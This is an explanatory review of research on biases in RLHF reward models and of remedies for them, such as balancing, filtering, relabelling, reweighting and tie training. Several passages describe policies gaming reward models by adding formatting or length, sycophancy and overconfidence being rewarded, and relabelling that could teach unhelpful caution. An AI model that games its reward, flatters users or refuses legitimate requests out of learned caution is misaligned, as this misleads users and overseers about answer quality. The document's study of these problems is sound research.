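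These percentages measure how consistently a model favours a pattern, not how strongly. If bold text added 0.01 points to every response's score, the bold version would win 100% of the pairs, but the share of bold responses would rise only from 50% to 52.5% under the formula above with λ at 0.1. Predicting what a policy will do therefore requires the size of the score difference.

The models' preferences also don't simply mirror their training data. Zephyr is a policy trained directly on UltraFeedback preferences, and Zhang, Xiong and colleagues derive its scores from how much training changed each response's probability. They describe its preferences as consistent with UltraFeedback, but their own counts suggest otherwise. Lists are much more common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses than in its rejected ones, yet Zephyr's scores show no preference for them. Exclamation marks are slightly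 less common in chosen responses, but Zephyr scores responses that contain them higher. Only its mild preference for links matches the data.

To test the connection directly, the researchers removed every pair containing the pattern from a filtered version of UltraFeedback, then added a few edited pairs in which the version with the pattern always won.

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Preference for lists | Preference for bold text |
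|---|---|---|
| None | 51% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61% |
| 0.35% | 74% | 66% |
| 0.70% | **77.5%** | **88%** |

The filtered dataset has at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is about 500 pairs or fewer, and 0.14% is about 100. This experiment shows that labels can cause a preference, which comparing existing models and datasets can't do. However, the added pairs gave an unusually clear signal, because the list was the only difference between the two responses and it won every time. In ordinary data, a list wins slightly more often than it loses and comes with many other differences, so a few hundred ordinary pairs would probably have much less effect.

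Later training increased the patterns further. The researchers had a Llama 3 model write five responses to each prompt, scored them with the reward model, and trained the policy to prefer the best to the worst. The policy used more bold text and lists afterwards, even when the reward model had been trained without the added pairs. In a second experiment, methods that repeatedly generate and score new responses led to more formatting than one round of this training. Adding formatting is easier for a policy than improving its answer, and each round also starts from a policy that already formats more, so it produces more of the formatted responses that score highly.

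### Newer reward models

Reward models have improved a great deal since those experiments, but researchers still find scores that rise with length regardless of content. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), they have found this ever since RLHF was first used on language models.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared reward models' preferences with people's on the same pairs of edited responses. They tested length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. Both versions were therefore rewrites, so a difference in score would not simply reflect GPT-4o having edited only one of them. Three people judged each pair.

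Having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with a reward model's choices but −0.12 with people's. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Disagreement was greatest for jargon and vagueness, at over 50%, and smallest for lists, at about 15%. The models didn't exaggerate every human weakness in this test, since people also strongly favoured lists, and the models favoured sycophantic responses no more than people did.

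Some of the edits changed more than the intended feature. In the paper's example of a wordy response about exercise, the longer version also recommends 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Someone may prefer it for those details.

All four reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its pairs and found that when only one response had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one had jargon. They conclude that models may turn subtle patterns in the data into much stronger preferences.

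Part of that apparent exaggeration arises because a reward model always chooses the response it scores higher, however small the difference. A model that had learned the 54.4% exactly would give jargon an advantage of 0.18 points, so it would choose jargon every time in pairs that differ only in jargon. It is more telling that people and models often had opposite preferences. People liked jargon less in the edited pairs than the training labels suggest, perhaps because jargon in ordinary responses often comes with expertise. The reward models kept rewarding jargon even after the researchers had separated it from expertise.

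In the most recent test, *BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) evaluated five reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which the voter had preferred the shorter, less formatted response. The models agreed with the voter on 20% to 51% of these pairs, with an average of 33%. These figures overstate the problem because the test includes only exceptions to voters' general preference for longer, more formatted responses. Even a reward model that predicted Chatbot Arena votes as well as possible would get many of these pairs wrong, and some of the votes may have been careless.

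RM-Bench's hard setting pairs a correct response with a wrong one that is more elaborately presented, so the right choice doesn't depend on taste. The same five models averaged 52.5% there, where guessing would give 50%, and their individual scores ranged from 45% to 60%. *SteerRM* (2026) likewise describes many reward models as close to random in this setting.

Liu, Miao and colleagues also trained policies against one reward model before and after reducing its dependence on such features. The policies trained on the corrected scores were less wordy and less sycophantic, and their quality was judged about the same. Since only the scores had changed, this is good evidence that the reward model's biases had been shaping the policy.

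*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) reports that rephrasing both responses without changing their meaning can reverse which one a reward model prefers. This happened even with recent models that rank near the top of public benchmarks. The researchers used the model's sensitivity to each word to search for rewordings that would cause a reversal, so their results show that such rewordings exist, but not how often an ordinary change of wording would cause one.

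Not all reward models favour length. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) found that standard reward models gave longer answers markedly lower scores on mathematical reasoning. But this comparison pools answers to different problems, and hard problems tend to have long solutions. Bradley–Terry training determines only the score differences between responses to the same prompt, so the lower average score for long answers may reflect differences between the problems more than the effect of length. Comparing correct solutions of different lengths to the same problem would be a better test.

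### Why more data does not solve the problem

Even with plenty of data, a reward model may not learn that length doesn't matter in itself. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Selective Tie Learning*, using a simplified setting in which raters care only about certain *core* features, such as accuracy, and the other features are *spurious*. Training can give weight to a spurious feature in two ways.

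- If chosen responses have more of the feature on average, it predicts the winner directly.
- If the feature tends to occur together with a core feature, some of the credit for the core feature goes to it.

Both patterns depend on how the pairs were made and which responses win, so collecting ten times as many pairs in the same way makes the estimates more precise but leaves the patterns in place.

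If the correct answers in a dataset also tend to be longer, a reward model can predict many of the human choices from length, which is much easier than checking facts. This shortcut fails only when longer answers are no longer more likely to be correct, which may well happen during policy training, because the policy can add words without adding facts.

### From labels to learned values

A reward model can learn a value that no rater holds. The clearest example is in Community Alignment, where discussing sustainability is associated with a 34-point drop in a response's win rate. Movva and colleagues attribute the drop to the topic's irrelevance to the prompts.

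At least two rules would fit these labels:

- Give lower scores to responses that discuss sustainability.
- Give lower scores to responses that bring up things the user didn't ask about.

The two rules make the same prediction when someone asks for help choosing an outfit for a formal event, but not when someone asks how to reduce the emissions from heating a house. On the heating question, the first rule would penalise the most useful answers. If the dataset contains few prompts like that one, the labels do little to determine which rule the reward model learns.

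The first rule's 33% win rate corresponds to a score difference of about −0.7. With λ at 0.1, that would divide the odds of mentioning sustainability by more than 1,000. This assumes the same idealised conditions as the earlier calculation, and that the reward model applies the penalty to every prompt.

Nobody has yet shown that this happens. Movva and colleagues warn that it could, but did not test a reward model on prompts where sustainability is relevant. Reward models also read the prompt, and one trained on a wide range of data may already represent relevance well enough to learn the second rule. A simple test would be to write answers to questions about home insulation or train travel, with and without the environmental facts, and see which ones a reward model trained on Community Alignment scores higher.

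The blog post *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* examines a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Its author used sparse autoencoders on the model's internal activity to find features that raise or lower the score, then checked them by writing new responses and by switching features off.

Saying "I don't know" lowered the reward score, and including web addresses lowered it a lot. Telling the user "you're right" and admitting a mistake raised it, even after the model had answered a simple factual question correctly. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to an answer about the capital of France also raised it.

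A reader of the post then counted two of these phrases in the training pairs.

| Text | Only in the chosen response | Only in the rejected response | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "https://" | 199 | 940 | 17% |
| "I don't know" | 165 | 230 | 42% |

The counts show the same pattern as the reward model, and they suggest how a reasonable judgment could become a crude rule. Chatbots of that period often invented web addresses, and crowdworkers would have been right to reject those. A reward model that can't distinguish real addresses from invented ones may penalise both. Similarly, a rater who rejected "I don't know" may have known that the question had an answer.

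The model was small and not very accurate, as the author acknowledges, and the search covered only the 2,000 pairs on which its scores differed most. The test responses were short and artificial. The model may have used these cues less crudely on responses like those in its training data.

Movva and colleagues connect raters' tendency to reject uncertain answers in HH-RLHF to earlier research which found that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident. There is also evidence for the step in between, as a reward model trained on the raters' choices penalised "I don't know". But the three findings come from different studies with different models, and nobody has shown that the raters' tendency caused the overconfidence. The raters may also have been rejecting deflection rather than uncertainty.

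The evidence that reward models learn from patterns in the labels is stronger for refusals. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chatbot Arena votes, whose strongest pattern is a dislike of refusals. On the safety part of RewardBench 2, the model chose the right response 8.9% of the time, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had learned nothing about safety would score near 25%, so this one had learned to favour unsafe responses. Reversing the labels on up to 1,000 of the relevant pairs raised the score well above chance, which is strong evidence that the votes caused the low score.

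### Where the inference is weak

Predicting a chatbot's behaviour from an audit takes several steps, some better supported by evidence than others. A visible pattern in the labels doesn't always reach the trained model, as Zephyr's lack of preference about lists shows. FsfairX has a strong preference for a pattern that is rare in its data. Base models may contribute to both results, because a reward model starts out as a language model that has already learned to associate some styles with good writing.

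A preference in the reward model may also have little effect on the policy. The policy must sometimes produce the favoured type of response already, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. In Shapira and colleagues' analysis, the shift is also small when the starting model nearly always behaves one way, unless the score difference is large relative to λ. A model that almost always states a fact correctly will therefore seldom learn to contradict it just because agreement scores slightly higher.

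Most of the controlled experiments used policies and reward models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, trained on public data. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues say they lacked the resources to train larger ones. Companies that build leading chatbots also use their own preference data, written principles and tasks that a program can check, and they seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to determine why a model writes in a particular style. If one of their models writes too many bullet points, Chatbot Arena votes are a plausible cause, but so are the company's own raters or the example answers used earlier in training. Identifying the cause would require training the same model with and without the suspected labels and comparing the two versions' responses.

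## Changing the data or the training after an audit

A developer who finds an unwanted preference in a dataset can collect new comparisons, edit the existing ones, change how the model trains on them, or let the model's behaviour vary between users. Collecting new comparisons deals with the problem at its source but costs the most. The cheaper remedies rely on existing pairs, in which length, formatting and quality are already confounded.

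### Collecting pairs that separate style from quality

If good answers in a dataset are usually long, it contains few pairs of a good short answer and a poor long one, but a developer can create them. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) explains how RM-Bench does this for testing. Each answer comes in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine pairs. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in three pairs, the wrong answer has it in another three, and the styles match in the rest.

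Raters could label pairs built on the same grid, so that style would no longer predict which answer is correct. Length and content would still not be fully separate, because a short version may leave out something useful.

Before paying anyone to label the pairs, a developer can also run the autoencoder from Movva and colleagues on them to check that the two responses in each pair differ in the intended ways.

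Another option is to ask for a separate rating on each criterion. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues think this is why format preferences are weaker in UltraFeedback. They offer a similar explanation for why ArmoRM, a reward model that scores several qualities separately, neither favoured nor penalised lists, although it still strongly favoured bold text.

Separate ratings can also reflect a preference for length. PRISM's participants tended to see longer answers as more factual, so a factuality rating may partly reward length. Chen and colleagues suggest asking people directly about concrete properties such as length.

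### Balancing and augmenting

Singhal and colleagues tried to remove the preference for length from existing data by balancing the pairs. They grouped pairs by the difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens. If, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer more often than it was 20 tokens shorter, they dropped pairs at random until the two counts matched.

They also tried adding pairs in which a prompt's own rejected response was labelled the winner over a chosen response to some other prompt. These pairs train the reward model to score a mediocre answer to the question above a good answer to a different one.

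The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between length and score.

| Dataset | Original data | Balanced by length | Random pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% / 0.72 | 52.6% / −0.13 | 62.5% / 0.35 |
| Stack Exchange | 70% / 0.55 | 61.9% / −0.09 | 72.6% / 0.37 |
| RLCD | 80% / 0.67 | 73.1% / **0.62** | 80% / 0.43 |

On WebGPT, balancing the data by length removed the reward model's correlation with length and nearly all of its accuracy. The original reward model had probably learned little that didn't depend on length. The loss of data is probably not the main reason for the drop in accuracy, because the longer response wins 55.7% of the time, and balancing would require dropping only about 11% of the pairs if longer responses win at a similar rate at every length difference.

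Balancing worked much better on Stack Exchange. The policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote 148 tokens on average, compared with 257 for the standard policy and 203 for the model before training. The simulated raters preferred its answers over the standard policy's 57% of the time, even though its reward model was 8 points less accurate. Held-out pairs have the same bias toward longer answers as the training data, so a reward model can be less accurate on them and still produce a better policy.

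RLCD's correlation barely changed. Balancing stops length from predicting the winner directly, but length can still be credited for another feature that tends to accompany it. This is the second route that Moya and colleagues describe.

Adding random pairs was the only change to the data that didn't reduce accuracy on any of the three datasets. Part of its effect on length may be accidental, because chosen responses are longer on average and the added pairs use them as the rejected responses. The policies' average output length fell from 230 tokens to 139 on WebGPT with no clear change in quality, but it stayed the same on Stack Exchange and rose from 94 to 112 on RLCD.

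Newer methods add preference pairs that target a single feature. *RewardExplainer* (2026) leaves the chosen response unchanged and rewrites the rejected one to include the suspected feature, such as needless detail. The reward model then has to learn to prefer the better answer even when the worse one has that feature. But the added feature always appears in the rejected response, so enough of these pairs could train the model to penalize the feature itself.

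Curating data against verbosity can overcorrect. According to *One Bias After Another*, some reward models trained on such data now prefer concise wrong answers to correct ones. Training that reduces one bias can also increase another. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested a version of FsfairX that other researchers had fine-tuned on data designed to reduce several biases. Its preference for bold text fell from 95.5% to 77.5%, but its preference for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

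### Filtering

Deleting every pair that contains an unwanted pattern seems safer because it adds nothing artificial. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues tested this twice on UltraFeedback. In the first experiment, the reward model saw no bold text in its preference data but still preferred the bold version of a response 57.5% of the time. This is weak evidence of a remaining preference, since the test used only 200 pairs. In the second experiment, the reward model showed no remaining preference. It chose bold text 49% of the time and lists 52.5% of the time, down from 89% and 92.5% without filtering.

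The filtering removed 57% of the training pairs. Scores on the four parts of RewardBench, a general test of reward models, fell by between 4 and 8 points. The researchers attribute the fall to the smaller dataset. They could have tested this by deleting the same number of pairs at random. A smaller drop in scores would have meant that the formatted responses contained something worth learning.

### Relabelling the votes against refusals

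Movva and colleagues kept the pairs but reversed some of the labels. They targeted Chatbot Arena votes against refusals, starting with the pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest.

Reversing 1,000 labels raised the reward model's accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 from 8.9% to 46.2%. Its scores on the other parts, including maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. This is a large gain from a small edit, but the model still got more than half of the safety questions wrong.

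The choice of pairs matters because the feature also detects evasions and half-answers, which voters can have good reason to reject. Reversing labels further down the list would eventually teach the reward model to favour unhelpful caution. A developer could check for this with RM-Bench, which separates safety prompts that a model should refuse from those it should answer.

The researchers also applied the reversed labels to the Chatbot Arena ranking. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 Elo points. A model rated 50 points above another should beat it about 57% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick dropped five places.

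Reversing votes makes the ranking harder to interpret, because it counts some visitors as having chosen the answer they turned down. Style control leaves every vote unchanged. The relabelled ranking may be a better guide to which model a company should deploy, but it no longer measures what the site's visitors prefer.

### Reweighting every pair

Wang and colleagues neither delete nor reverse anything. Their method, called patterning, gives each pair more or less influence on training.

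The researchers first train a reward model in the usual way, then sample many slightly altered copies of it. If the copies that fit a given training pair better also tend to do better on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, then giving that training pair more weight should help on the hard pairs. They estimate this effect for every training pair and solve for the weights that should make the model better on the hard pairs and worse on the easy ones, where style favours the correct answer. Then they train again from the start with those weights.

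| RM-Bench pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Easy: correct answer has the more elaborate style | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal: styles match | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard: wrong answer has the more elaborate style | 42.4% | **56.6%** |

The gain on hard pairs almost equals the loss on easy ones, and accuracy fell slightly where the styles match. Style therefore counts for less in the new model's scores, but the model isn't better at judging content. RewardBench 2 is a more independent test because the researchers didn't use it to set the weights, and the model's score there fell by only 1.4 points.

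The new model did much worse on safety prompts that it should have favoured answering. Each weight belongs to a particular pair, so Wang and colleagues could trace most of this drop to a small class of training pairs, and they confirmed this with an experiment that left those pairs out. They then set separate targets for each subject and difficulty. The gain on hard pairs shrank to 10.2 points and the loss on easy pairs to 5.6 points, but the loss on RewardBench 2 grew to 4.3 points.

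The weights also worked for smaller and larger models in the same family, and partly for a Llama model. This suggests they reflect the data and not just the model that produced them.

### Training on ties

Moya and colleagues train with *ties*, pairs of responses that are equally good and differ only in surface features. They choose the winner of each pair at random, so the surface features can't predict the label.

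Let m be the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. Averaged over both results of the coin flip, the quantity that training tries to reduce is

−½ [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)], where σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

The loss on a tied pair is smallest, at 0.69, when the model scores both responses equally. If the model scores the version with emoji 2 points higher, the loss is 1.13, so training moves the scores closer together. The size of this effect is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the scores. This is 0.76 for a difference of 2 points, 0.10 for a difference of 0.2, and zero when the scores are already equal.

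Picking ties at random therefore wastes many of them. *Selective tie learning* first trains a model on the ordinary pairs, then uses it to score a pool of candidate ties. It keeps the ties with the largest score differences, in either direction, and trains a new model on the ordinary pairs plus these ties. The researchers also derived a more exact rule, which estimates how much each tie would reduce the model's overall reliance on surface features. That rule needs much more computation and did no better with the language models they tested.

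Researchers fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model recommended one of two hotels. The right choice depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, but seven irrelevant details, such as the building's age, were also correlated with the better hotel in the training data. In the second, the safer of two responses was always correct, and in the training data it usually contained more emoji. The test data reversed these correlations, so a model that relied on them would do badly.

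| Task | 500 random ties | 500 selected ties |
|---|---|---|
| Hotels | 74.6% | **92.1%** |
| Emoji | 59.3% | **68.4%** |

On hotels, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. The advantage shrinks as the number used approaches the size of the pool, because both methods then use nearly the same ties.

The method requires tied pairs whose responses are equally good. These are easy to make for emoji, since a program can delete the emoji without changing the words. They are much harder to make for length, because calling a long answer and its shortened version a tie assumes that the extra words had no value, which is the point in dispute.

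### Separate scores and fitted corrections

Two other methods change the training without new pairs. The first uses separate reward heads, so the reward model gives each response one score for quality and another for a surface feature such as length. The model learns to predict the rater's choice from both scores together, with a penalty for correlation between the quality score and the feature. After training, the developer keeps only the quality score.

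Zhang, Xiong and colleagues applied this method to bold text and lists. The preference for bold text fell to 50.5% and the preference for lists to 53%, about as low as with deletion. RewardBench scores barely fell overall, and the reasoning score rose. At first the method worked poorly for bold text, which is so rare that many training batches contained none. The researchers fixed this by grouping the pairs with formatting together and applying the penalty only to them.

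Bias fitting, a method from Zhao and colleagues, allows for scores that don't rise steadily with length. They train an ordinary reward model, then a small network that predicts its score from length alone. They then alternate between training the reward model to predict choices, while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions, and updating the small network. The predicted scores rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then levelled off. A fixed penalty per word would therefore subtract more from the scores of long answers than their length had added.

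These are the accuracies on HH-RLHF test pairs, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward model | All pairs | Chosen response longer | Rejected response longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Separate heads | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Bias fitting | 69.8% | 73.6% | **65.7%** |

Zhao and colleagues treat similar accuracy in the last two columns as a sign of success, which is right only if raters don't value length. If people do prefer some extra detail, even an ideal reward model would predict their choices better when the chosen response is longer, because those choices fit that general preference.

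The results for policies are more persuasive. After training on labels from the corrected reward model, a policy's answers averaged 174 tokens instead of 254. The policy also beat the starting model 67% of the time, versus 62% for the policy trained with the standard reward model. GPT-4 was the judge, and its bias toward longer answers would have put the shorter ones at a disadvantage. With a Gemma model, the gain was less than two points.

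### Checking a correction

Some tests reward overcorrection. A rule that always picks the plainer response would score 100% on RM-Bench's hard pairs, and one that always picks the shorter response would score 100% on the Chatbot Arena test that Liu, Miao and colleagues built. Results on pairs like these mean little without results on pairs where the longer response is better.

A correction can also push the policy towards a different shortcut. In an experiment from *Reward Bias Substitution*, a Llama model trained with a penalty on length wrote shorter answers, as intended. But it also became overconfident and answered fewer open-ended factual questions correctly, although its score on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The same training without the penalty caused neither problem. One explanation is that sounding certain had become an easier way to earn reward than adding words.

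The researchers prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the bias elsewhere or overcorrected, because a policy writes new responses during training, and features that were harmless in the test set may matter there. They recommend training policies against the corrected reward model, or using it to pick the best of several responses, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness in the results. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed has enough reported evidence to establish success by this standard. The safety gain from relabelling and the RM-Bench gain from reweighting are both scores on fixed pairs, so they can't establish success either.

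### Keeping the variety in preferences

A developer may also want to keep a preference without letting training exaggerate it. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to hold the mix of preferences steady while a model trains repeatedly on its own responses. GPT-4o first infers which qualities, such as conciseness or format, decided each choice in the original data. A classifier then predicts which qualities suit each new prompt, and the researchers adjust its predictions so that their overall mix matches the original data. The model receives the selected qualities as instructions before it answers.

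Models trained this way drifted less towards the dominant preferences, and their answers also lengthened less, although the method doesn't target length. But the original data came from UltraFeedback, so the mix of preferences they preserved came from GPT-4 rather than human raters. GPT-4o's guesses about the reasons for each choice may also be wrong.

Personalisation goes further by learning what each person likes. Movva and colleagues did this in Community Alignment for the feature on which raters differ most, whether a response uses prose or lists. They estimated the average preference from less active raters, then adjusted it for each more active rater using up to 16 of that person's conversations. This raised the AUC on the rater's other conversations by up to 1.1 points. Choosing conversations whose responses differed most in format worked better than choosing at random when only a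 few could be used.

The average gain from personalisation is small partly because most raters already share the general preference for lists. The 18% who prefer prose may benefit much more. Movva and colleagues also value being able to choose which features to personalise. Adapting to someone's taste in formatting carries little risk, whereas adapting to their politics could put them in an echo chamber.

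In PRISM, personal information helped even less. Chen and colleagues' basic model, which treated everyone alike, put 65.8% of response pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information, people's written comments on other conversations, added 0.13 percentage points. A better model with no personal information added 1.11. Adding people's demographics and experience with language models made the predictions worse. The participants may have had too few conversations for a model to learn their tastes. But Chen and colleagues also cite *PRISM-X* (2026), which recruited 530 of the same people two years later and found only marginal gains from fine-tuning models on an individual's preferences.

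For some features, a developer doesn't need to infer anything. A person who dislikes bullet points can say so in a settings menu.

### Who decides what counts as an error

Before removing a preference, someone has to decide that it is a mistake. This decision is easiest when the raters themselves would agree. For example, a crowdworker who missed a factual error because the answer sounded confident would probably want the label changed.

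Chatbot Arena visitors who asked for something dangerous and voted for the model that supplied it over one that refused were choosing what they wanted. Movva and colleagues call such votes misaligned, but the conflict is with other people's safety. There are good reasons to override these votes, but a developer who does so is making a safety policy and should call it that rather than data cleaning.

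It is harder to decide whether to correct preferences for length and formatting, because overriding them protects nobody else and can make answers less useful to the raters themselves. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that formatting can cause trouble even if people truly like it, because policies exploit the preference so easily. This supports limiting how far training amplifies the preference, but not removing it. A developer could aim for a policy that uses lists about as often as raters choose them, and could vary the correction with the request. Zhao and colleagues mention an existing method that analyses the prompt before adjusting for length, which makes sense when some users ask for a summary and others for a full explanation.

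Developers could also show raters a sample of the choices they intend to override, explain the suspected error, and ask whether the original choice should stand. This is fairly easy with relabelling, because the developer has a list of every label it reversed. A penalty on correlation changes the scores of all responses, so there is no such list to review.
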